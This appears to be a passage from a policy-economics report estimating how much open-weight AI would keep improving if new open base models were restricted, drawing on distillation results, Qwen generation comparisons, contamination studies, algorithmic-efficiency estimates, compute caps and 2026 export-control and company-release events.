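| 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 108 | 112 | 114 | 16 |
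| 5 | 5 | 1 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 105 | 107.5 | 108.75 | 21.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 102 | 103 | 103.5 | 26.5 |

Over three years, the result depends mostly on the split between e and n. Raising n from 2 to 8 quadruples the progress made without new bases, while raising d from 0.5 to 1 increases it by only about 70%. Over ten years, d matters more. Developers would gain 10n if d were 1 but just under 2n if d were 0.5, and in the second case their total would never exceed 2n. In all six rows, open-source AI keeps improving but makes less progress than it would have without the restriction.

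The model also gives the value of a single extra base. If one new base is added to the fourth row at the end of the first year, with none after it, capability is then 110 instead of 105. The base is therefore worth 5 points on release, although comparing it with the old base as first published would suggest 10. A year later the figures are 115 and 107.5, and the year after that 117.5 and 108.75. The gap widens because the new base also gives developers fresh material to work on. If d were 1, the gap would stay at 5.

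The model represents capability as one number, but d clearly differs between tasks, because software scores on the V3 base kept rising after science scores had levelled off. The model also assumes that new methods would keep arriving after training stopped, and that each method adds as much to an old base as to a new one. Researchers can test the second assumption by giving several bases the same later training.

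### What R1's lessons did for Qwen and Llama

DeepSeek's distillation of R1 was a large experiment of this kind, because the Qwen and Llama models all learned from the same examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives these scores, in percent, for the two most closely matched pairs of models. MATH-500 has 500 competition math problems, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
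|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

The maker of the base hardly mattered. The biggest difference within a pair is five points on the AIME, or one or two of the test's 30 problems. When *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 52.3%, give or take 6.3 points, which is more than the five-point difference. DeepSeek had also built that model on a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), whereas the Llama model was a generalist. Size mattered far more. The smallest Qwen model in the experiment, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the same AIME.

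An outside test found less even results. In *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama both before and after the fine-tuning. But in logical reasoning, R1's examples improved the Llama models by about 20% and the Qwen models by 9.5%, so the family that started behind in the first comparison gained more. Several models also got worse at understanding or writing ordinary text, which DeepSeek's own reasoning tests would not detect.

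When a strong teacher model is available, a second base model of about the same age and size adds little for mathematics and code. The teacher's own base matters more, because R1 required the V3 base, and through R1 that base improved six smaller models from developers who had no part in making it.

Base models differ more when they have no teacher to copy. DeepSeek first tried pure reinforcement learning on two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer and did not improve meaningfully on the AIME. The same approach worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and *DeepSeek-R1* advises other researchers to use large models for this. Yet it also reports that Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. Qwen2-Math-7B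 is no bigger than either model that failed, so its mathematical pretraining probably made the difference. In a long freeze, without better teachers, such differences between base models would matter more than the near-ties in the table.

### From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.5

Comparing successive generations from one company removes some of the differences between makers. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) collects scores from before and after later training for several generations of Qwen. It includes two bases of equal size that a project called General-Reasoner trained by reinforcement learning. The scores are for MATH-500:

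| Base model | Who did the later training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | General-Reasoner | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | General-Reasoner | 79.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Alibaba | 66.5% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 89.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 88.1% | 92.1% |

By the definition above, the marginal value of the newer 14-billion-parameter base is 8.2 points (85.2 − 77.0). Comparing the finished new model with the unmodified old base would give 18.2 points, more than twice as much.

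On this one test, reinforcement learning cut errors by almost the same proportion for both bases, as the simple model assumes. The older model's error rate fell from 33.0% to 23.0%, a cut of 30%, and the newer one's fell from 20.8% to 14.8%, a cut of 29%. The older base gained more points, 10 compared with 6, because it had more mistakes left to correct. Changing the base while keeping the training the same cut errors by 36%, so a generation of pretraining was worth slightly more than this round of reinforcement learning.

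These figures are less precise than they look. The table has two starting scores for what appears to be the same Qwen3 base, 79.2% and 66.5%, probably because the tests prompted it differently. That gap is larger than any difference between the generations.

In the Qwen3.5 rows, a base with 4 billion parameters scored 89.6% before post-training, higher than the finished Qwen3 model more than three times its size. Post-training then lowered its score slightly. *Inherited, Not Invented* tracks how often models write "wait", as reasoning models tend to do when they stop to reconsider. The Qwen3 bases almost never wrote it, while the Qwen3.5 bases wrote it about one to two times per thousand tokens before any post-training. Their pretraining data apparently included text from reasoning models, either because Alibaba added it or because it had spread across the web. Some of what looks like progress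 in the new base is therefore part of post-training done during pretraining. People could give an old base much of the same material, though perhaps not fit it into 4 billion parameters.

An older base can also look better at first and end up worse. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen models to complete tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Qwen 2.5 32B began with a much higher success rate than the Qwen 3 models, whose reasoning was too long. After training, its best results on the hardest tasks were substantially lower than theirs. The paper attributes this to the older base, but the models seem to have already been through Alibaba's post-training, so differences in that post-training may also explain the gap.

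*SanSi* (2026) describes small models fine-tuned to make decisions, all on the same 12,800 items. Two recipes applied to the Qwen3.5-4B base gave 73.8% and 74.3%. Changing the base had a larger effect. SmolLM2-1.7B reached 58.4%, while the newer and only slightly bigger Qwen3.5-2B reached 66.7%. The SanSi model builds on Ouro-1.4B, which can pass its input through the same layers several times. Before fine-tuning, Ouro was 13.7 points behind Qwen3.5-4B. SanSi, using eight passes, finished 1.8 points behind. Here fine-tuning and extra computation made up for most of a large difference in size, but only because Ouro's makers had designed it to loop.

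### Rewards that shouldn't have worked

Many comparisons between base models use mathematics tests, where much of the apparent difference may come from memorization and habit. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, applied the same reinforcement learning to ten models, changing only what was rewarded. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 when correct answers were rewarded, 24.1 when wrong answers were rewarded, and 21.4 when rewards were random. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or nothing from the wrong-answer and random rewards, and some got worse.

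Part of the explanation is a habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves a problem by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code:

0.65 × 60.9% + 0.35 × 28.0% ≈ 49%

Meaningless rewards pushed the share of answers that used code to 90% or more. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the score to about 58%, a gain of eight or nine points, which leaves most of the 21-point gain from random rewards unexplained. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a rule in the training method that limits how far each step can move the model. As a side effect, the rule reinforces whatever the model was already inclined to do.

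The test questions had probably also leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published in May 2025, after Qwen 2.5, neither model completed any of the questions. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On those, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, random rewards did not help reliably, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch a model that has seen the test questions from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

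These results weaken the comparison between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, because both scores came from MATH-500. If those questions appeared more often in the newer base model's training data, some of its 8.2-point advantage comes from memorization. But training with real rewards still improved results on fresh questions, so contamination doesn't explain all the gains from later training.

A very small part of a base model's training can change how much it gains from later training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two snapshots of the same OLMo 2 model. One came from the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, the next stage, in which developers use more carefully chosen text. Both then trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later snapshot gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6.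 With a different set of stored answers, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points. The extra text was 0.13% of the total. At the training speed reported for Olmo 3, training on it would take around 180 GPU-hours, or roughly $500. Gains from random rewards are weak evidence of real skill, but the experiment shows that extra training outsiders could afford can make a base model respond very differently to later training.

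### Thousands of models at once

Controlled experiments cover only a few models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, took the opposite approach and collected scores for about 7,000. For each of six tests, they estimated how high the best post-trained models reach at each level of pretraining compute. They ignored the top 2% as possible outliers and fitted an S-shaped curve:

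best score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the compute used to pretrain the base model, y₀ is the lowest score, L is the difference between y₀ and the ceiling, and a and β set where the curve rises and how steeply. For a base model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the curves give scores of 83% for following instructions, 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics test and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

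To test whether the curves shift over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, up to March 2025. On four tests, including MMLU-Pro and a set of hard science questions, the old curve still fitted. Newer models scored higher on these tests when their base models had been trained with more compute, while more recent bases and better post-training made little difference. On the hardest mathematics, the curve kept shifting upward, but either newer bases or newer methods could have caused this.

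Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) find a similar pattern in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They study the practice of training a model on the kind of task a test contains, which falls short of cheating. Newer models seem to get more out of each unit of compute on MMLU, an older relative of MMLU-Pro, but after adjusting for this practice, the researchers find that new and old models follow the same curve of score against compute. On that test, a new base model would then add little if it were the same size as an old one, but a good deal if it were larger.

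The large survey also suggests which rows of the simple model fit which skills. On MMLU-Pro, base models without post-training score close to the best post-trained ones, so most of what that test measures is already in the base model. In mathematics and instruction following they score far below, and later work supplies much of the result. Reasoning training can still raise MMLU-Pro scores, however. R1 scored 84.0%, compared with 75.9% for the ordinary V3 chat model from the same base. DeepSeek credits the gain mainly to science and engineering questions, where reasoning helps. Most of the models in the survey's leaderboard periods predate the spread of reasoning training.

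*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) makes the strongest claim for the importance of post-training. It tests heavy fine-tuning on models with little or no pretraining, and argues that post-training matters most for scores on specific tasks such as competition mathematics. A short pretraining run helped even though it included no specialist text, so the paper suggests that the benefit came from better starting weights and basic language. If these results hold more widely, even a mediocre old base model would be good enough for a well-defined task with plenty of examples. They are weak evidence about general assistants, whose users ask for things nobody prepared examples of.

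### What people stop using when a model arrives

Test scores don't show what an improvement is worth to the people who use it. Economists approach this through substitution, using the diversion ratio:

diversion ratio = fall in use of the old model / rise in use of the new one

A ratio near 1 means users moved existing work from one model to the other, so they gained the difference in quality and price. If the ratio is near 0, the new model attracted work nobody was giving the old one, and its users would have lost more if it had never appeared.

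Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and examined three launches closely. Each new model gained users quickly, and its use stabilized within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fell, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B showed no obvious change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, use of its likely rivals did not fall, although the new model soon overtook them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without a clear drop in use of other models, but its first version was free.

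Fradkin interprets the two Gemini launches as expanding the market. But OpenRouter was growing at the time from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion, which makes substitution hard to see. A rival model could lose many customers to the new one, and its total usage would still look flat if newcomers replaced them. If a large app joined OpenRouter in the same week as a launch, its traffic could also be mistaken for demand created by the new model. Fradkin lists both kinds of problem and calls the study descriptive.

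The popular apps in the data each used a mixture of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued to be used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it cost more ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a well-known coding test (60.4%, compared with 72.9%). Its users may have valued something the test didn't measure, or their tools may have worked better with Claude. Either way, a ten-point gain on a benchmark doesn't have a fixed value.

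All three of these models are closed, and a launch doesn't always involve a new base model. R1, for example, reused the V3 base. Companies rarely disclose whether a new version started from a new pretraining run. Counts of what happens after launches, including the 2026 adoption figures for GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5, measure the value of whole products, not just their base models.

### A small difference in quality and a large one in price

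Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech compared open and closed models on OpenRouter in 2025. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release, quickly narrowed the gap, and cost 87% less to run, according to MIT Sloan. Closed models still processed nearly 80% of the tokens.

At those prices, a customer who pays $1.00 for a closed model could have had an open one for $0.13. If the customer knew this and chose freely, the difference in quality must be worth at least $0.87 to them, nearly seven times the price of the open model. In that case, a new base that removed the last 10% of the gap would be extremely valuable. But *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) describes value "left on the table" when organisations overlook open alternatives. If many customers haven't compared the two, their spending reflects habit and convenience,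 and they might overlook a better open base too.

The balance on OpenRouter has since shifted toward open models. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports a later snapshot in which open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens that could be attributed to either open or closed models. Stronger open base models probably contributed, and better post-training, lower prices and a change in who uses the service may have too. This figure and the earlier one may not count tokens in the same way, but the shift makes it harder to argue that customers were permanently attached to closed models.

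### Value to users and profit to the maker

A new base model can be worth a lot to users and still lose money for the company that trained it. This is common with open-weight models, because anyone can run them and competition between hosting companies keeps prices low. Most of the 87% saving goes to customers.

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face to model how companies choose their degree of openness and how developers choose among their models. It estimates that the short-term benefits of openness to companies covered less than half of its costs at the time. Companies that publish weights must therefore expect later benefits, such as a larger following among developers. A forecast of whether they will continue has to start from those expectations, because the benefit to users doesn't pay for the training.

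Profit can also exceed the benefit to users. When a slightly better model wins a rival's customers, its maker gains all their spending, while the customers gain only the slight improvement. On OpenRouter, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Anthropic's own earlier model, so the company may have gained little new revenue even though users were clearly better off. Investors' enthusiasm for a new training run is therefore a poor guide to its marginal value.

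### Separating the base from everything else

None of these studies isolates what a new base model contributes. The distillation experiment compared base models of similar age, the Qwen generations differ in training data as well as release date, and the usage figures measure finished products.

*How2Everything* (2026), a paper on instructions for practical tasks, comes closest to measuring this. It applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to snapshots of Olmo 3 7B from different points in pretraining. The gains required a fairly mature base, so this later training was not merely teaching a format. Since the architecture and the recipe stayed the same, the difference must come from pretraining. But the snapshots all come from one run, and nobody outside the lab is choosing between a half-trained base and a finished one.

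A proper test would take equal-sized bases from, say, 2024, 2025 and 2026 and give each one the best post-training recipe from each of those years, making nine models. Researchers would tune all nine with equal care, allow equal computation per answer and use test questions written after the newest base's cutoff. Differences between bases under one recipe would estimate e, and differences between recipes on one base would estimate n. If the newest recipe improved the 2024 base much less than the 2026 one, the two kinds of progress would depend on each other, and old weights would fall behind faster than the simple model predicts. Zhang and colleagues already sort models released after March 2025 by whether their bases come from old or new families. That is a useful start, but it relies on models uploaded by developers, who may have put their best work into the newest bases.

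Usage records could also show how much a new base model affects demand. Nothing that users gained from R1, V3.1 or V3.2 came from a new base. Researchers could measure how much usage shifted from other models after these launches, and compare that with the shift after launches that did introduce a new base, at similar prices and with similar publicity. OpenRouter has the daily usage figures, but for many models, especially closed ones, researchers don't know whether the company had trained a new base.

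## Would new open base models stop appearing?

The freeze argument depends on a restriction ending the supply of new open base models, and only some restrictions would do that. A worldwide ban would stop almost all of it. A worldwide compute cap would limit the size of new models but might not stop them from improving, and a rule in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to publish. The effect of each restriction also depends on what companies would have published without it, which changed several times during 2026 without any law requiring it.

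### A worldwide ban on new base models

If every country banned new base models and enforced the ban, no company could openly train one. New open weights could then come only from existing models or from secret training.

Companies have many finished models whose weights they have never published. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in August 2026 and committed to releasing its weights five days later, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). A ban on training would still allow such releases, but it would make them rarer, because a company that can't train a replacement has more reason to keep its existing model closed.

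Hidden training would be possible only on a small scale. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Pretraining the smaller Olmo 3 model took about 214,000 GPU-hours, so 16 chips would need about 18 months to repeat it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that small clusters can do more each year as algorithms become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell to a third each year, then after three years those 16 chips could train an equally good model in three weeks. Kimi K2.5, however, took about 24 times as much compute as the smaller Olmo 3 model, and a run of that size needs a data centre that inspectors could find.

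### Open models and the proposed caps

Most of the leading open models were trained with less compute than the thresholds in American law. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The other figures below are estimates based on the usual rule of thumb.

| Model | Training compute | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁶ |
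|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.5 × 10²³ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 6 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Largest Chinese runs, October 2026 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

A cap of 10²⁶ would therefore let open developers use about five times the compute of the largest Chinese runs. A cap of 10²⁵ would force the biggest Chinese laboratories to halve the compute in their largest runs. The draft treaty sets the lowest cap in the table. The compute totals for existing runs probably understate what went into the finished models, because companies rarely say how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

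### What a run at the cap gains each year

A cap fixes the number of operations, but developers keep learning to get more from each one. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g every year, a run at the cap after t years is worth:

effective compute = cap × gᵗ

New open base models would keep appearing under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and they would get better as training became more efficient. Over three years, efficiency would rise 27-fold if it tripled each year and 216-fold if it grew sixfold each year. Developers would need a 20-fold gain to match what a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP can achieve with today's methods. That would take 2.7 years at the slower rate and 1.7 years at the faster one.

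The true rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The requirement therefore fell 2.8-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period. The study covers only pretraining and ends before developers began training models to reason at length.

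More recent estimates are higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on a general index of ability, he measured how fast the least compute needed to reach that score fell. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Overall, he expected a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% chance that the figure was between 2 and 200.

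One commenter objected that the method was unreliable because the estimated yearly reduction ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold across individual scores. Developers may also have trained later models more heavily for the tests, and reasoning models replace some training compute with more computation on each answer. Scher replied that leaving out two models the commenter distrusted lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. But the commenter's forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold reduction, which Scher also thought quite likely.

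Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and arrives at a gain of about 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Much of it consists of trend lines fitted to a few models whose training compute outsiders had to guess. One of the firmer cases compares two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, which took about the same amount of compute to train. gpt-oss-20b, the newer model, does far better on MMLU, which implies a gain of two to five times a year.

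| Yearly gain | Basis | Gain after three years | A run of 10²⁵ would then be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 27-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 times | An intermediate value | 216-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 1,000-fold | 10²⁸ |
| 20 times | Scher's expectation | 8,000-fold | 8 × 10²⁸ |

The last two rows are poor guides to progress under a cap because they measure how quickly followers catch up with a level others have already reached, and followers can train on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. Under a worldwide cap, developers could still learn from models trained before it, but nobody would be training larger teachers.

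### Whether the gains depend on larger runs

A more basic objection is that efficiency may have risen quickly only because training runs were growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Those innovations, together with others from the literature, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. The researchers attribute most of the rest of the 22,000-fold gain to improvements that save a larger share of compute as runs get larger.

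They write the gain as a function of compute, f(C). A new method then needs only C / f(C) operations to match an old method that uses C. For the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, the gain was about 6 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's account of the experiments. At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²², Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a combined gain of 3,360:

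352 (transformers) × 3.7 (a better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two factors grow with scale, but the third doesn't. Under a cap, C stops growing, so f(C) does too. Developers would keep the benefit of transformers but would no longer gain more from them each year by building bigger models.

Gundlach and colleagues' numbers allow a rough estimate of what would be left. If the 2.6-fold gain accumulated over the six years from 2017 to 2023, another three years at that pace would bring a 1.6-fold gain. They also cite published estimates of up to 3-fold for better data and 1.7-fold for better tokenizers, though they consider both highly uncertain. Including those raises the three-year gain to about 3.6-fold, still far below 27-fold. At that pace, it would take about seven years for runs capped at 10²⁴ to make up a 20-fold difference. The estimate leaves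 out post-training, which seems a large omission given the DeepSeek and Cursor models.

This is probably too pessimistic. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the 2023 figure is a long extrapolation. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in their historical data and judged it negligible, although they had no controlled experiments. Epoch AI also points out that models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, which it attributes mainly to better data.

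*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation of the result. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the training compute. The conventional assumption is that capability equals A × T, so better algorithms always help. In the extreme opposite case,

capability = min(A, T) × T

and once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until somebody trains with more compute. But researchers may have found methods that favour large runs *because* they expected runs to keep growing. Under a cap, they would have reason to look for methods that work well at the size they were allowed.

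Gundlach and colleagues also worry that researchers may overlook ideas that pay off only at large scale, because those ideas may look unimpressive in small tests. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half could have been developed even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, or more operations than it took to train GPT-2. The count gives minor adjustments and major breakthroughs equal weight, so half of the innovations may represent much less than half of the gain. But the transformer's advantage was already 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, and those budgets were tiny compared with any cap now under discussion. Developers who have to stay below the cap would also have no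 use for an idea that helps only above it.

A fixed compute cap would probably slow the improvement of open base models, perhaps a good deal, without stopping it. But regulators may lower the cap as training becomes more efficient, which would come close to a true freeze. *The Closing Window* recommends this, and anyone who wants a cap because powerful models are dangerous will want it too. To hold the best allowed model at the same level, a cap of 10²⁵ would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ after three years if efficiency tripled annually, or to 4.6 × 10²² if it rose sixfold each year. The second figure is less than a fifth of the compute used to train the smaller Olmo 3 model.

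### Who publishes open base models now

No single country could end the supply of new open base models. China has the most suppliers, and usually the strongest, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai (which makes the GLM models), MiniMax and Xiaomi. In the United States, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon, Thinking Machines Lab and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI have all published open weights. Europe's best-known suppliers are Mistral in France, which makes language models, and Black Forest Labs in Germany, which makes image models.

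The American position in open-weight models improved abruptly at the end of 2026. In mid-November, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small was the best Western open-weight model in a while but still far behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026). On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, which has about a trillion parameters. *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) puts Ergo at about 38 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with the low 40s for Kimi K3.1 Pro and perhaps the low 30s for GLM 5.3.

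If China alone stopped new open releases, developers elsewhere would lose the best open model but still have one only a few points behind it. A month earlier, the loss would have been much larger. If the United States alone banned new base models, the strongest open-weight models would still come from China, but far fewer new models would have public training data, because Olmo and Nemotron are both American.

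Many companies have enough money to train replacements, as Howard noted, but money alone wouldn't produce them quickly. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in an exchange quoted by Lambert that the obstacle is talent. He says most of the best researchers work at a few closed laboratories, and some well-funded companies have repeatedly fallen behind Chinese companies. Amazon is a partial counterexample, because it closed its advanced AI laboratory in July but produced a strong model five months later, which hardly anyone expected.

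### What China's export controls would change

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk, a company would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information that could endanger national security if it leaked. If so, the controls would cover fewer models.

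The compute threshold would not apply to any model yet. The parameter threshold matters more, because Chinese laboratories work around their chip shortage by building very large models that use only a fraction of their weights on each token. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and expects other laboratories to exceed the threshold with their next releases. Alibaba says it plans models of between five and ten trillion parameters. Laboratories could also design models just under the threshold, which would limit the size of Chinese open models but still allow the much smaller ones that most people can run.

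The draft doesn't cover weights that are already public, and the government has promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source technology. Early signs suggest the government is letting releases continue. Companies had to start registering covered exports immediately, and by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became downloadable while the draft was still open for comment.

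Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as showing that Beijing could shut off the supply if it chose. Webster (2026) had made a similar point in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Xi Jinping had just called for encouraging open source, which many observers took as settled policy, but he also demanded security and control in the same speech. The freeze argument works only if every major supplier stops, and China now has a legal way to stop its own suppliers without forbidding any training.

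### What American chip controls would change

The United States can affect Chinese open models by restricting access to the chips used to train them. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies remote access to a "significant" amount of computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers remote access used to train models that are then provided to Chinese entities.

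DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million GPU-hours, which 750 comparable chips could complete in five months. Running at 40% of their peak speed, the same chips would need more than two years for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese laboratory that rents chips abroad without a licence could therefore make a model like V3 but would struggle to repeat the largest Chinese runs. Laboratories can also use chips inside China, including Chinese ones. One competitive open-weight model involved no Nvidia hardware, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* (2026). Chinese laboratories would probably produce fewer or smaller base models and gain more from training efficiently.

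Unlike limits on training, American restrictions on downloading Chinese models would still let developers elsewhere build on those models. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) found strong resistance to such a ban among entrepreneurs and investors, who feared depending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If the United States restricted Chinese weights while China restricted the export of its best models, American developers would depend almost entirely on a few domestic companies.

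### Releases without any restriction

Those companies have changed course often. *Life After Llama* describes how Meta, which had done more for open weights than any other American company, launched its first new model in a year, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Two days before the launch, Axios' *Meta to open source versions of its next AI models* (2026) had reported that Meta would publish some versions of its new models but keep some of the largest to itself. Alibaba had recently kept its most powerful Qwen models to itself too.

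In August, Meta turned back towards open weights, releasing the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and promising the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2. Mark Zuckerberg gave competition with China as a reason, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). He wrote that restricting foreign open models would not work and that American ones should be the best in the world. Patience also suggests a commercial motive, since open models could get Meta onto hardware that other companies control. No training law caused the closed launch in April or the return to open weights in August.

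Nvidia's support for open models depended heavily on its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who funded them generously and defended them in Washington. He resigned with immediate effect on 12 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* and ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. Lambert expects the money to "very likely dry up" while the company concentrates on stability. Nvidia still has a financial reason to continue, because open models spread demand for chips among many customers, whereas a few dominant laboratories could design their own chips. It announced another open model, Nemotron 4 Super, on 1 December, but this is weak evidence of future funding because work on the model must have begun well before Huang left.

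Companies are also still looking for a way to earn money from open weights. Amazon released Ergo under a licence that requires some users to share revenue. Lambert says such licences are becoming more common, though he doesn't know whether they work. He thinks the chip shortage hurts open models, because hosts that can't get enough chips have little reason to compete on price. If revenue-sharing fails and chips remain scarce, some suppliers will probably stop publishing open weights, regardless of what governments do.

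People can therefore blame a restriction for a decline that would have happened anyway. A restriction can also make a temporary pause in open releases permanent. Meta returned to open weights within four months because it had the staff, the chips and the legal freedom to train new models. Under a ban, a company that had stopped publishing its models could not resume by training a new one.

### A pause for the largest developers only

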